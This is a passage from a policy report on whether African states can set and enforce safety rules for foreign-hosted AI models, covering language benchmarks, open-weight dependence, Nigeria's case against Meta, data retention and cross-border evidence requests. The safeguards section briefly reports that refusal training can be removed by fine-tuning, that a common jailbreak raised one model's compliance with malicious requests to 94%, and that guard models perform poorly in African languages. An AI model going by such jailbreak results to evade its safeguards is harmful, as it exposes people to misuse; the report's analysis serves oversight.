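| Azime and colleagues' readiness report | GPT-4.1: 67.0 | Gemma 3 27B: 52.6 | 79% |
| Moore and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 26.9 | Kimi K2: 20.9 | 78% |
| Azime and colleagues' *AfriGuard* | GPT-5.6 Luna: 92.1 | Gemma 4 31B: 62.4 | 68% |

The tests measure different things, so the table doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AfriGuard may overstate the gap for two reasons. First, another OpenAI model scored the answers and might have favoured Luna, although people checked a sample. Gemma trailed Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash by only 14 points. Second, this part of the test left out the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which has about 90 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B. Size may not help much, though. *Afri-MCQA*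 (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, found that larger open-weight models did little or no better than smaller ones in African languages.

Kimi K3 did well in the test closest to the nurse's situation. With support from the Gates Foundation, the company Gooey.AI compared models on spoken health questions, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched an expert's. In *Low-Resource Language Evaluations*, Kimi K3 scored highest in Igbo, with 0.55 against 0.51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it took about 23 seconds to answer and GPT-5.6 Sol took 15. Closed Gemini models scored highest in Hausa (0.71) and Nigerian Fulfulde (0.59). The best open-weight model can match closed ones in some languages, but the Igbo scores are too low to trust any of these models with a dose unless a person checks it.

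African languages also take more computing power to process, because models split their words into more pieces, or tokens. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), Qwen 3 needs twice as many tokens for Swahili as for the same text in English, and over five times as many for Amharic. Gemma 4 needs 1.7 times as many for Swahili and 2.5 times as many for Amharic. A GPU that runs Qwen 3 can therefore serve only about half as many people in Swahili as in English.

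### Models built in Africa

Most African models start from a foreign open-weight model, which a local team trains further on African text. *Sunflower* (2025) reports better translation than any earlier system in 24 of Uganda's 31 languages. The models in *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which cover 20 African languages, start from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Nigeria's N-ATLAS starts from a Llama model. The South African company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM from scratch, but the model has only 0.4 billion parameters.

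This dependence is weaker than dependence on a hosted model. According to Xinhua, Sunflower's developers first chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better than its American rivals and cost less. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports that they used Google's Gemma for newer work because its small models need less computing power, fit on phones and handle both speech and text. They could switch because they had their own Ugandan data and knew how to train a model on it. African governments could reduce their dependence on any one developer by paying for more such data, which costs far less than a large data centre.

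Foreign companies are still involved at nearly every stage. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues used xAI's Grok 3 to write test questions, Google's software to translate them, Nvidia's chips to train models and OpenAI's model to score the answers. Google's charitable arm helped pay for the work. African native speakers checked the questions and translations, which the foreign tools couldn't do reliably. If such a project were cut off, its developers could keep the data and finished models but would have trouble making the next version.

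### Who provides the safeguards

Suppliers that host their models also monitor them for misuse. Segun and colleagues report that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's 2024 presidential election. If the account holders had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no supplier would have seen them writing the comments.

Downloaded models have usually had some training to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo it with further training. It may also be weak to begin with. In the US Commerce Department's 2025 tests, a common jailbreak got one DeepSeek model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

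Operators can add a guard model, a separate program that flags unsafe requests, but existing ones work poorly in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of the guard models they tested scored 53% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, when guessing would score about 50%. They also trained their own guard models with 270 million parameters each, which did about as well as some models 30 times larger. These can run on an ordinary computer, so a clinic wouldn't need a second GPU.

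Testing whether a model is safe also requires people who speak the language. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. A developer who improves such a model's Wolof could therefore make it more dangerous, even if it refuses as many harmful requests as before.

Running a model locally makes this testing easier. Officials can put the same question to the same version thousands of times, without the supplier knowing or changing anything. But they can't rule out hidden behaviour by reading the parameters. CrowdStrike found the problem with Tibet only because it thought to test for it. A health ministry that runs its own model would need staff to write such tests, watch for misuse and repeat the tests after every update. Neighbouring countries could share some of this work, since a set of test questions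 in Swahili is useful in both Kenya and Tanzania.

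## Whether states can set binding safety rules for AI hosted abroad

Suppose Kenya required every AI model that gives dosing advice to pass a test on Kenyan treatment guidelines. To protect patients, the rule would have to cover a supplier whose servers are in Virginia, the supplier would have to obey it, and the government would have to keep it in force even if the supplier or the US government objected. African states already have much of the legal authority they need, but they find it harder to make companies comply. In the best-documented attempt, Nigeria's data regulator dropped most of its orders to Meta.

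### How a law can apply to a server abroad

A state can regulate what a company does to people on its territory even if the company has no office there. Kenya's data protection act of 2019 covers companies abroad that process data about people in Kenya, and Nigeria and Rwanda have similar laws. South Africa's narrower act covers a foreign company only if it uses some means of processing inside the country, so a supplier that runs its model entirely abroad could argue that it is exempt.

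A bill pending in Nigeria's National Assembly, the *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), would apply this approach to AI. It covers anyone, "whether established in Nigeria or outside Nigeria", who develops, operates or makes available an AI system that people use or rely on in Nigeria. The regulator could demand documents, require audits, and suspend activities that pose imminent or serious risks. Read literally, the bill would give Alibaba duties in Nigeria if a start-up in Lagos downloaded one of its Qwen models.

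A state can enforce such a law only if the company has something to lose by ignoring it. Starlink needs a licence to use radio spectrum, whereas a hosted model needs none. A government can still license the people who use the model. Kenya's health authorities could forbid clinics to use a dosing app until its developer produced test results, and the developer could run the test over the internet without help from the model's supplier. A ministry can also write safety requirements into its own contracts, though these don't protect anyone who uses the model privately.

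Fines are harder to collect from an American company with no local assets, because American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. A government can order its banks to stop paying the supplier, but this doesn't affect people who use a free version. It can also order telecoms operators to block the service. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, then announced that the company had accepted its conditions. During the block, people used VPNs to reach the site, and businesses that relied on Twitter lost customers.

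Companies obey some rules with little resistance. Kenya and Nigeria require foreign digital companies to charge value-added tax, and many of the large ones do. Customers bear the cost, and the companies already collect such taxes in dozens of other countries.

A state can enforce its rules more easily when a company has staff and equipment in the country. In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. The scanners were in Kenya, so the police could stop the scanning. Nigerian senators have also taken an interest in this kind of leverage, and their business before the July 2026 recess included offices for social media platforms, as Ogundapo reports in *NASS Roundup* (2026).

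### AI laws and bills in five countries

None of the five countries below is known to have a dedicated AI act in force. Their regulators have to rely on older laws, mainly about personal data.

| Country | AI-specific rules in December 2026 | Main existing law for AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Senate committee recommends dropping a bill; national policy in draft | Data Protection Act, 2019 |
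| Nigeria | Bill at third reading in July, with no passage reported since | Data Protection Act, 2023; competition and consumer act, 2018 |
| Egypt | National strategy, 2025 | Data protection law, 2020 |
| South Africa | Draft policy withdrawn; new draft expected in March 2027 at the earliest | Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013 |
| Rwanda | National policy, 2023 | Data protection law, 2021 |

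Data protection laws cover only some of the risks. The allAfrica opinion article *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026) argues that Nigeria's data protection act governs what happens to data but largely misses what AI systems do with it, such as biased credit scoring. If a model recommended a dangerous dose to the nurse without misusing the patient's data, the data regulator might have no case.

South Africa's government published its draft AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal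 of draft AI Policy* (2026). Moloto calls the episode a farce because officials had apparently used AI to help write rules for AI.

South Africa has been slow to replace its withdrawn AI policy. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). In September, Malatsi promised a new draft by March (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026). The draft will stay secret until Cabinet approves it for comment, which is not due before March 2027 (Whitehead, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026). In November, the officials redrafting it told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs, who are now considering a dedicated AI act (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026). Even a finished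 policy would not bind suppliers until Parliament or a regulator turned it into law.

Kenyan Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would have created a commissioner with powers to register AI systems, audit them and investigate complaints. Companies could have been fined up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and some offences would have carried up to two years in prison. The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*).

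In December the committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and said legislation should wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The government had opened a public consultation on that policy in July, according to allAfrica's *Govt Opens Public Participation On Kenya's AI Policy* (2026).

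The committee had a reasonable concern about start-ups, but a bill can set different rules for them than for OpenAI. A $39,000 fine might close a small company in Nairobi but would barely affect a large foreign supplier. Nigeria's bill, for example, adjusts each company's duties to its technical and economic capacity.

Nigeria's digital economy bill has been close to passing for over a year. Lawmakers said in November 2025 that both chambers would pass it that week, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance* (2025). In June 2026 the bill was still "nearing passage" in the Senate, according to NALTF's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure* (2026). In July the committee chairman, Shuaib Salisu, promised it within weeks and said he had amended it again in 2026 to match a United Nations convention on cybercrime, according to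 THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026).

### Nigeria's case against Meta

Nigeria has gone further in enforcing existing law. In July 2024 its competition and consumer regulator, the FCCPC, fined Meta and WhatsApp $220 million after a 38-month joint investigation with the data protection authority. The FCCPC found that Meta had, among other violations, shared Nigerians' data without authorisation, as ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million* reported. It told WhatsApp to get users' explicit consent for sharing their data, stop passing it to Facebook and others, and return to its 2016 data-sharing policy, according to Techeconomy.

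Meta appealed to a specialist tribunal and lost on nearly every point. On 25 April 2025 the tribunal upheld the fine and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. It ruled that the FCCPC had the legal authority to act on privacy and had given the companies a fair hearing, but it set aside one order for lack of a sufficient legal basis (FCCPC (2025)).

Meanwhile, after a separate 17-month investigation, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission ordered Meta in February 2025 to pay $32.8 million and make a series of changes. With a further fine from the advertising regulator, Meta's total liability came to $290 million, according to Techpoint Africa. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $200.97 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so it took in $290 million about every 13 hours.

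The commission's orders threatened Meta's business in Nigeria more than the fine did. One order forbade Meta to send data out of the country without the commission's approval. Facebook depends on servers abroad, so Meta could not legally run it in Nigeria if the commission refused. Meta challenged the orders in court in March 2025 and warned that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country.

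The FCCPC called Meta's threat to withdraw "a calculated move aimed at inducing negative public reaction", Techpoint Africa reported. In *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and African digital rights organisations urged Meta to comply and warned that a withdrawal would leave millions of people without a main means of communication. Such a threat puts pressure on a regulator because of this risk to users.

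Two months after the FCCPC's June 2025 payment deadline, Meta had not left and all its services were still running. It was unclear then whether Meta had paid the $220 million.

On 3 October 2025, the day the court was due to give its decision, the two sides announced that they had agreed to settle the data protection case. They signed the agreement on 30 October and a judge approved it four days later, but neither side published the terms. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies and described the terms in April 2026, in a report that allAfrica republished as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta*.

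| The commission's orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pay $32.8 million | Fine set aside; Meta pays the commission's legal fees |
| Get express consent before using personal data for targeted advertising | Have "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Stop sending data abroad without the commission's approval | Have safeguards for transfers |
| Stop collecting data about people who don't use its services | Not specifically addressed |
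| Assess how its algorithms affect human rights and democracy | Meet the act's general requirements for impact assessments |
| Give Nigerians similar opportunities to users in Europe and the United States | Dropped |

The commission disputes part of this account. Its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, later said that the commission had not waived the entire fine, that Meta had paid some of it to the government, and that joint initiatives had covered the rest (TheNigeriaLawyer). The initiatives included privacy campaigns on Facebook in early 2026. Dosekun didn't say how much Meta had paid, and the settlement as Premium Times describes it doesn't mention such a payment.

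Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that Nigerian law already required most of what Meta promised, and that there was no strong evidence that Meta had changed how it treats Nigerians' data. The commission keeps its authority to act on new breaches, but after investigating for 17 months, it exchanged specific orders for a promise of "best endeavours".

The shutdown threat may not have been the main reason. Meta had also argued that the commission denied it a fair hearing, and the commission may have feared losing on that point. The sequence of events fits either explanation.

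### When a threat to leave is credible

A company in Meta's position can comply, leave, or stay and ignore the rule. Suppose it earns a yearly profit R in the country. Complying costs c a year there, plus p a year elsewhere if other governments copy the rule. If it ignores the rule, it expects to lose e a year in fines and other penalties.

- A threat to leave is credible if c + p is greater than R.
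- The company will ignore the rule if e is less than both c + p and R.
- It will comply if c + p is less than both R and e.

As an illustration, if Meta made a profit of $2 a year from each of the 60 million Nigerians whose data the commission was concerned about, it would make $120 million a year in total. If asking for consent to targeted advertising cost Meta 30% of that, it would lose $36 million a year and still have good reason to stay. But if countries that together brought in ten times as much profit copied the rule, Meta would lose another $360 million a year. It would therefore be better off leaving Nigeria if that persuaded the other countries not to copy the rule.

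A regulator can have more leverage over a foreign AI company when other countries could make the same demands. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The Italian authority was applying European law, so OpenAI could have faced the same demands from other EU countries if it had abandoned Italy. African states would gain some of this leverage by adopting the same rule together.

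African states could also copy rules that companies already follow elsewhere. Ndatse says the privacy features Nigerians see on Meta's platforms are part of a global system that stricter European rules helped shape. Extending an existing feature to Nigeria costs a company little and sets no new precedent. But European rules won't cover local needs such as testing AI on Kenyan treatment guidelines.

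Large fines help only up to a point. Rwanda's data protection law allows an administrative fine of 1% of a company's global turnover, which would be $500 million for an AI company with revenue of $50 billion. But a supplier with no assets in Rwanda would leave rather than pay more than the Rwandan market was worth to it. Fortune reports that Meta agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement in the United States, 78 times the FCCPC's fine, over claims that its apps had hooked children. The American market is worth far more to Meta than the settlement.

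### Whether AI companies need African customers

AI companies probably have less to lose in Africa than Meta does. An extra Facebook user costs Meta little and sees advertising. An AI company pays for computing each time someone asks its model a question, so it may lose money on free users. Anthropic still excluded seven African countries after it began serving Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, apparently without much harm to its business.

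Suppose an AI company has revenue of $50 billion a year and earns 0.3% of it, or $150 million, in Africa, in line with the continent's estimated share of public cloud use. If a fifth of that $150 million comes from Nigeria, the company's revenue there is $30 million and its profit, at a 20% margin, is $6 million.

Now suppose Nigeria requires safety tests in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo that cost the company $1 million a year. No other country copies the requirement, so the company could not credibly threaten to leave. But under the pending bill, the maximum penalty is 2% of Nigerian revenue or 10 million naira (about $7,000), whichever is higher. For this company that is $600,000, so if it expected one such penalty a year and no other consequences, it would save money by ignoring the rule.

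The bill's other powers could change this. The regulator could order the company to compensate people it had harmed or to hand over its profits from a violation. A year's suspension of the service would eliminate the company's $6 million profit. But the regulator would need good evidence to justify a suspension, which would also cut off Nigerians who relied on the service.

A supplier may have good reason to comply even when the market is small. The company in the example would rather spend $1 million than lose $6 million, and it may expect the market to grow. Anthropic has also sought agreements with Rwanda and Kenya, and a public dispute over patient safety would damage its chances of getting others. African regulators are therefore most likely to succeed with specific requirements that cost little to meet. A company could much more easily refuse a rule that made it redesign a model for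 all its customers.

### Pressure from the United States

Even if a company would rather comply with a rule than leave, its home government may try to have the rule removed. In February 2025, three days after Nigeria's data commission issued its orders to Meta, President Trump signed a memorandum saying his administration would consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. No public evidence shows that the United States pressed Nigeria over the case, so the timing could be a coincidence.

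Reuters reported a year later that the State Department had instructed American diplomats to oppose data-sovereignty laws. According to the internal cable Reuters had seen, such laws disrupt data flows, raise costs, limit AI and cloud services, and can help governments censor people. The concern about censorship is fair in countries such as Uganda, which shut down the internet before its 2026 election. But a rule that made suppliers keep records of medical advice in Kenya could meet the same opposition, even if it was meant to protect patients.

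Such pressure has worked on Canada, a rich country with strong institutions. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

Trade agreements can make concessions harder to reverse. In its October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia agreed not to require American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary technology as a condition of doing business. An African government that accepted similar wording might still be able to require tests of a model's answers, but would have trouble requiring access to the model itself. African states have also agreed among themselves to limit demands for source code, in the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area.

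Many African countries have duty-free access to the American market under AGOA, a US law. To be eligible, a country must be making progress towards removing barriers to American trade and investment, and the US president decides whether it qualifies. In February 2026 Congress extended the programme only to the end of the year. The US Trade Representative has for years listed Nigeria's rules on storing data locally as a trade barrier. A government that wants to protect its clothing exports therefore has reason to hesitate before adopting an AI rule that the US might also treat as a barrier.

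The threat of tariffs has weakened somewhat. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Other trade laws still allow tariffs, but most require an investigation first, which would give an African government time to negotiate.

### Kenya's health-data agreement

The United States also sought access to data through a $1.6 billion health agreement that Kenya signed on 4 December 2025. Kenya is to receive up to about $320 million a year for five years and raise its own health spending by $850 million. After a lawsuit and pressure from civil society, the two governments amended the agreement so that Kenyan law prevails.

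The High Court suspended the transfer of health data a week after the signing. The Court of Appeal later lifted the suspension temporarily, and its final ruling was due on 30 October 2026, according to ICTworks. Unless that ruling went against the government, Kenya can share data under the amended terms.

The case was about data, not an AI safety rule, but it is useful evidence because the terms changed even though the Kenyan government wanted the money and had already signed. An independent court can strengthen a government's position in such negotiations. A health minister who refuses an American request may put the whole agreement at risk, but after a judge has intervened, the minister can tell the Americans that the courts will accept only a different text. This works only if the government can't easily overrule its courts and someone in the country is willing to sue.

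### Whether the main obstacle is at home

A sceptic could argue that foreign companies and governments have had little to do with Africa's lack of AI laws. South African officials damaged their own policy with invented sources, Kenyan senators objected to what a bill would do to Kenyan start-ups, and Nigerian lawmakers have missed their own deadlines. No supplier is known to have threatened to withdraw over any of these proposals. Moloto describes research that also identifies domestic obstacles in Central Africa, where corruption and poor infrastructure are problems and powerful people resist digitalisation.

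Regulators also work more slowly than AI companies. The FCCPC's joint investigation of Meta took 38 months. OpenAI moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 in less time than that after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. A regulator that took 38 months to investigate a dangerous model would probably decide after the supplier had retired it. Hiring engineers and test-writers might speed up the investigation, but owning a data centre would not by itself.

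The sceptic is right about why most of the rules don't yet exist. But that is weaker evidence about what will happen once they do, because suppliers have little reason to threaten a government over a stalled bill. Lobbying is also mostly private, so it could have contributed to some of the delays.

Nigeria had dealt with many of the domestic obstacles when it took on Meta. It had a law, two regulators willing to enforce it, and a tribunal that upheld the largest fine. Its data commission still settled for much less than it had ordered. Canada also gave up a tax its parliament had passed. Better institutions would therefore help African states write rules and defend them in court, but would not be enough to keep those rules in place when a large company or the United States opposes them.

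Kenya can avoid part of this problem by placing duties on people it already regulates. A clinic needs a licence, and a Kenyan developer has a bank account and an office in the country. Kenya could require both to use only models that have passed a dosing test. Foreign suppliers wouldn't have to agree to this rule, and a supplier whose model failed the test would lose its Kenyan health customers. The rule would not cover a patient at home who asks ChatGPT about a dose.

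## Whether states can investigate harm caused by AI hosted abroad

A dosing test won't catch every dangerous answer, so a state also needs to be able to find out what went wrong after a patient is hurt. In a hypothetical case, a Kenyan nurse asks a clinic's app on 1 March how much of a drug to give a child. The app sends the question to a model on an American supplier's servers, and the answer is ten times too high. The child dies two days later. The family complains on 10 April, and the health authorities open an investigation on 20 April.

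The investigator first has to work out whether the nurse mistyped the child's weight, the app garbled the question, or the model got the dose wrong. If it was the model, the investigator needs to know how often it makes this mistake and whether the supplier knew.

### The evidence and who holds it

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's file | The clinic | As long as Kenyan rules require |
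| The question and answer | The app's developer, if the app saves them, and usually the supplier | The developer decides; often 30 days at the supplier, sometimes no time at all |
| The model version and settings | The developer and the supplier | Each decides |
| The system instructions, hidden text that tells the model how to behave | The developer, though the supplier may add its own | Developers may overwrite them at the next update |
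| Safety-test results | The supplier, which may publish a summary | The supplier decides |
| People who can explain what happened | The clinic, the developer and the supplier | Until they change jobs |

If the developer is in Nairobi, a Kenyan court could order it to hand over much of this. A developer that kept full records could provide the nurse's questions and the model's answers without the supplier's help. But only the supplier can say how many other clinics got similar answers, or disclose the results of its own tests.

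### How long suppliers keep conversations

OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of its API for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer to comply with the law or protect people from harm. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, so OpenAI doesn't keep their questions and answers.

Anthropic doesn't offer that choice for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 9 June 2026, even for organisations that have zero retention on older models. Anthropic elsewhere calls this a minimum, because it keeps conversations longer for safety investigations or legal reasons.

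In the hypothetical case, a supplier that followed the 30-day rule would have deleted the nurse's conversation on 31 March, ten days before the family complained. Its automatic checks for misuse probably wouldn't have led it to keep the conversation, because a nurse's question about a dose looks innocent.

It can also be unclear which company to ask. Anthropic's policy is that when customers use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained conversations stay there. But Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 to share them with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the model as unavailable to customers who haven't agreed to share data. An investigator would be wise to write to both Anthropic and the cloud provider.

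Records that belong to the customer are easier for Kenya to get. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that are private to the developer's project and separate from Google's abuse logs. In one of its two main Gemini interfaces, Google turns these logs on by default for projects created since 26 October 2026, but developers can turn them off.

OpenAI is moving in a similar direction for a different reason. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which conversations stay on machines the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem that automated checks find. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's policy. Hospitals have good reasons to prefer OpenAI's approach. It also puts the evidence in Kenya if the customer is a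 Kenyan developer, but if the customer is an app company in London, the evidence is still abroad and OpenAI has no copy.

Kenya could remove much of the uncertainty by making clinic apps save every question, answer, model version and set of instructions for, say, five years. Storage would cost almost nothing, since an exchange of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of text and a million such exchanges would fit on a phone. The EU's AI Act will similarly require users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months.

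But such an archive would contain patients' most private details. Huawei staff have allegedly helped African governments read their opponents' messages, so the rule should also require encryption and a court order for access.

### Asking the United States for records

If only the supplier has the records, prosecutors in a criminal case usually seek them through mutual legal assistance. Kenyan prosecutors, for example, would send a request to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers would check it and ask an American court to order the company to hand them over. The records would then be sent back through the same offices.

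South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Morocco and Algeria have mutual legal assistance treaties with the United States, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *How African Countries Can Benefit from the Emerging Reform Initiatives*, written around 2020, says only the first three do. Kenya has no such treaty, but its courts can send a letter rogatory, a formal request from one country's courts to another's. American courts review both kinds of request before any disclosure, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

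Both routes are slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that treaty requests took about ten months on average. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* page, a dramatic rise in requests for electronic evidence has slowed responses.

An investigator can ask for records to be preserved in the meantime. Under US law, a company must preserve records for 90 days if an American authority asks, and for another 90 if the authority renews the request. A Kenyan investigator would have to persuade American officials to ask, or hope that the company agreed voluntarily. Neither route would recover a conversation that the company had already deleted.

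Mutual legal assistance is meant for criminal cases, so a health regulator may have no right to use it if the model gave bad advice but nobody committed an offence.

Kenya could write to the supplier directly, but a 1986 US law generally forbids communications companies from giving the content of messages to foreign governments. They can volunteer other details, such as who owns an account. It isn't clear how far this law, written with email in mind, covers conversations with an AI model. The law allows disclosure if the sender or recipient consents, so the investigator should get the nurse's consent and have the developer request its own account's records from the supplier.

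African authorities have seldom asked foreign technology companies directly for user data. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that in 2019 they made 63 requests to Microsoft, Facebook, Google and Twitter, and the companies rejected most of them. Authorities worldwide made about 257,500, so Africa's share was roughly one in 4,000. Part of this gap originates with African authorities and could be reduced by training, since police may not know how to request the data.

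The Gambia asked a US court to make Facebook hand over posts and messages from accounts the company had removed, for use in its genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. A magistrate judge granted the request in September 2021, but in December a more senior judge reversed the part of the order covering the accounts' content, because a 1986 US law forbade Facebook to disclose it. The Gambia had American lawyers and a case of worldwide importance, which few investigators of a dosing error by an AI system would have.

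### The CLOUD Act and the cybercrime conventions

The US CLOUD Act lets the US government sign agreements with foreign governments that allow their police to send orders for data about serious crimes directly to American companies, without a US court reviewing each order (Balsillie Papers, *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, 2026). CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* reports that only the United Kingdom and Australia have concluded agreements. The Justice Department's page also covers talks with Canada and the European Union, but no African state.

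To qualify, a country needs strong legal protection for privacy and civil liberties. The Cross-Border Data Forum doubts that many African states would satisfy American officials. The requirement has some merit, because a government that jails its critics could use fast access to conversations to find more of them. But it also denies that access to honest investigators in the same country.

Three conventions offer other routes:

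- The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime is the most useful with American suppliers, because the United States belongs to it and members can request help without a separate treaty. Ghana, Mauritius, Morocco and Senegal had joined by 2020, and Nigeria joined in 2022.
- The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection took effect in June 2023, after 15 states had ratified it. Kenya was not one of the 15. It encourages members to sign agreements on legal assistance with each other, which could help if the developer were in Ghana and the patient in Zambia. It places no duties on the United States.
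- The UN cybercrime convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It covers electronic evidence of any serious crime, which usually means one punishable by at least four years in prison. The United States did not sign in Hanoi, but China did.

The UN convention might therefore help more with DeepSeek than with OpenAI. Chinese companies currently need their government's approval before giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators.

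African data laws can keep data from leaving a country, but they don't give investigators access to records already abroad. More than 40 African countries have built legal frameworks for data, according to Lawfare, and Kenya's High Court relied on two data laws when it suspended the American health agreement.

### The Ethiopian case against Meta

Kenyan courts have gone further than most in hearing claims against foreign technology companies. In December 2022 two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and a Kenyan legal group, the Katiba Institute, filed a petition against Meta in Nairobi. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the 2020–2022 war in Tigray.

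Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. Tekle, who worked for Amnesty International, says he can't safely return to Ethiopia because of false posts about him (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The petitioners want Meta to set up two funds for victims, worth £1.8 billion in total (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025).

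Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the case because the company isn't registered in Kenya and Facebook's terms require disputes to be heard in American courts. Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected this argument on 3 April 2025. Capital FM (2025) reports that he based jurisdiction on the work of content moderators in Kenya, who review posts and remove those that break Facebook's rules.

The court relied on the moderation centre in Nairobi being open when the petitioners filed. Sama, the outsourcing company that ran the centre, stopped this work in March 2023, three months after the petition, so Meta might have had a stronger argument if the petitioners had waited until that summer. The supplier in the dosing case may never have had staff in Kenya. A claimant would need another connection, such as the harm to a Kenyan patient or the sale of the service to a Kenyan developer.

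The judge also sent the case to the Chief Justice, who appoints a panel of judges for petitions that raise substantial legal questions. Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025).

In November 2026, nearly four years after the petitioners filed the case, the two sides were still disputing which evidence the court could consider. The petitioners had applied to add new material, and the court was due to hear Meta's objections on 12 November.

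Most of the public evidence has come from sources other than Meta's disclosures to the court. The petition cites an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which interviewed Ethiopian families. Amnesty has documented the posts. Gathimba argues that, to protect its engagement figures, Facebook chose milder measures than removing hateful posts. To prove that Meta's algorithms spread the posts about Meareg's father, the petitioners would probably need the company's records of how many people saw them and why. No Kenyan court is known to have ordered Meta to produce such records.

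### The content moderators' cases

The moderators have sued too. Sama handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein (2023) in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama over working conditions and his dismissal. In 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued over mass redundancies.

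Meta again argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Scoop's *Addressing Hate Speech And Incitement* reports that Meta lost in the labour court and in the Court of Appeal, but these rulings only allowed the cases to continue. In February 2026 the court postponed a ruling in two of them, which delayed the trial, according to Capital News (2026).

Thirty former moderators are also seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from the two companies, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called in November 2026 for compensation and for investigations into the companies.

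These claimants have better access to evidence than the Ethiopians because they can describe what they saw and how their managers treated them. A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, and their lawyers filed the reports in court. None of this required American permission. A hosted model's safety team could give equally useful testimony, but its members mostly live in the United States or Britain, and a Kenyan court can't easily summon them.

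The Kenyan government has been less willing than the country's courts to confront Meta. Gathimba argues that the government has effectively sided with the company because it wants outsourcing jobs. Those jobs also give Kenya witnesses and a basis for jurisdiction, which it would lose if the companies left.

### Investigations that succeeded

Kenya got further in investigating Worldcoin, the iris-scanning project. After the government suspended it in 2023, police searched a warehouse in Nairobi and seized machines and documents. A parliamentary committee questioned the head of the company behind it. The criminal investigation ended in 2024 without charges.

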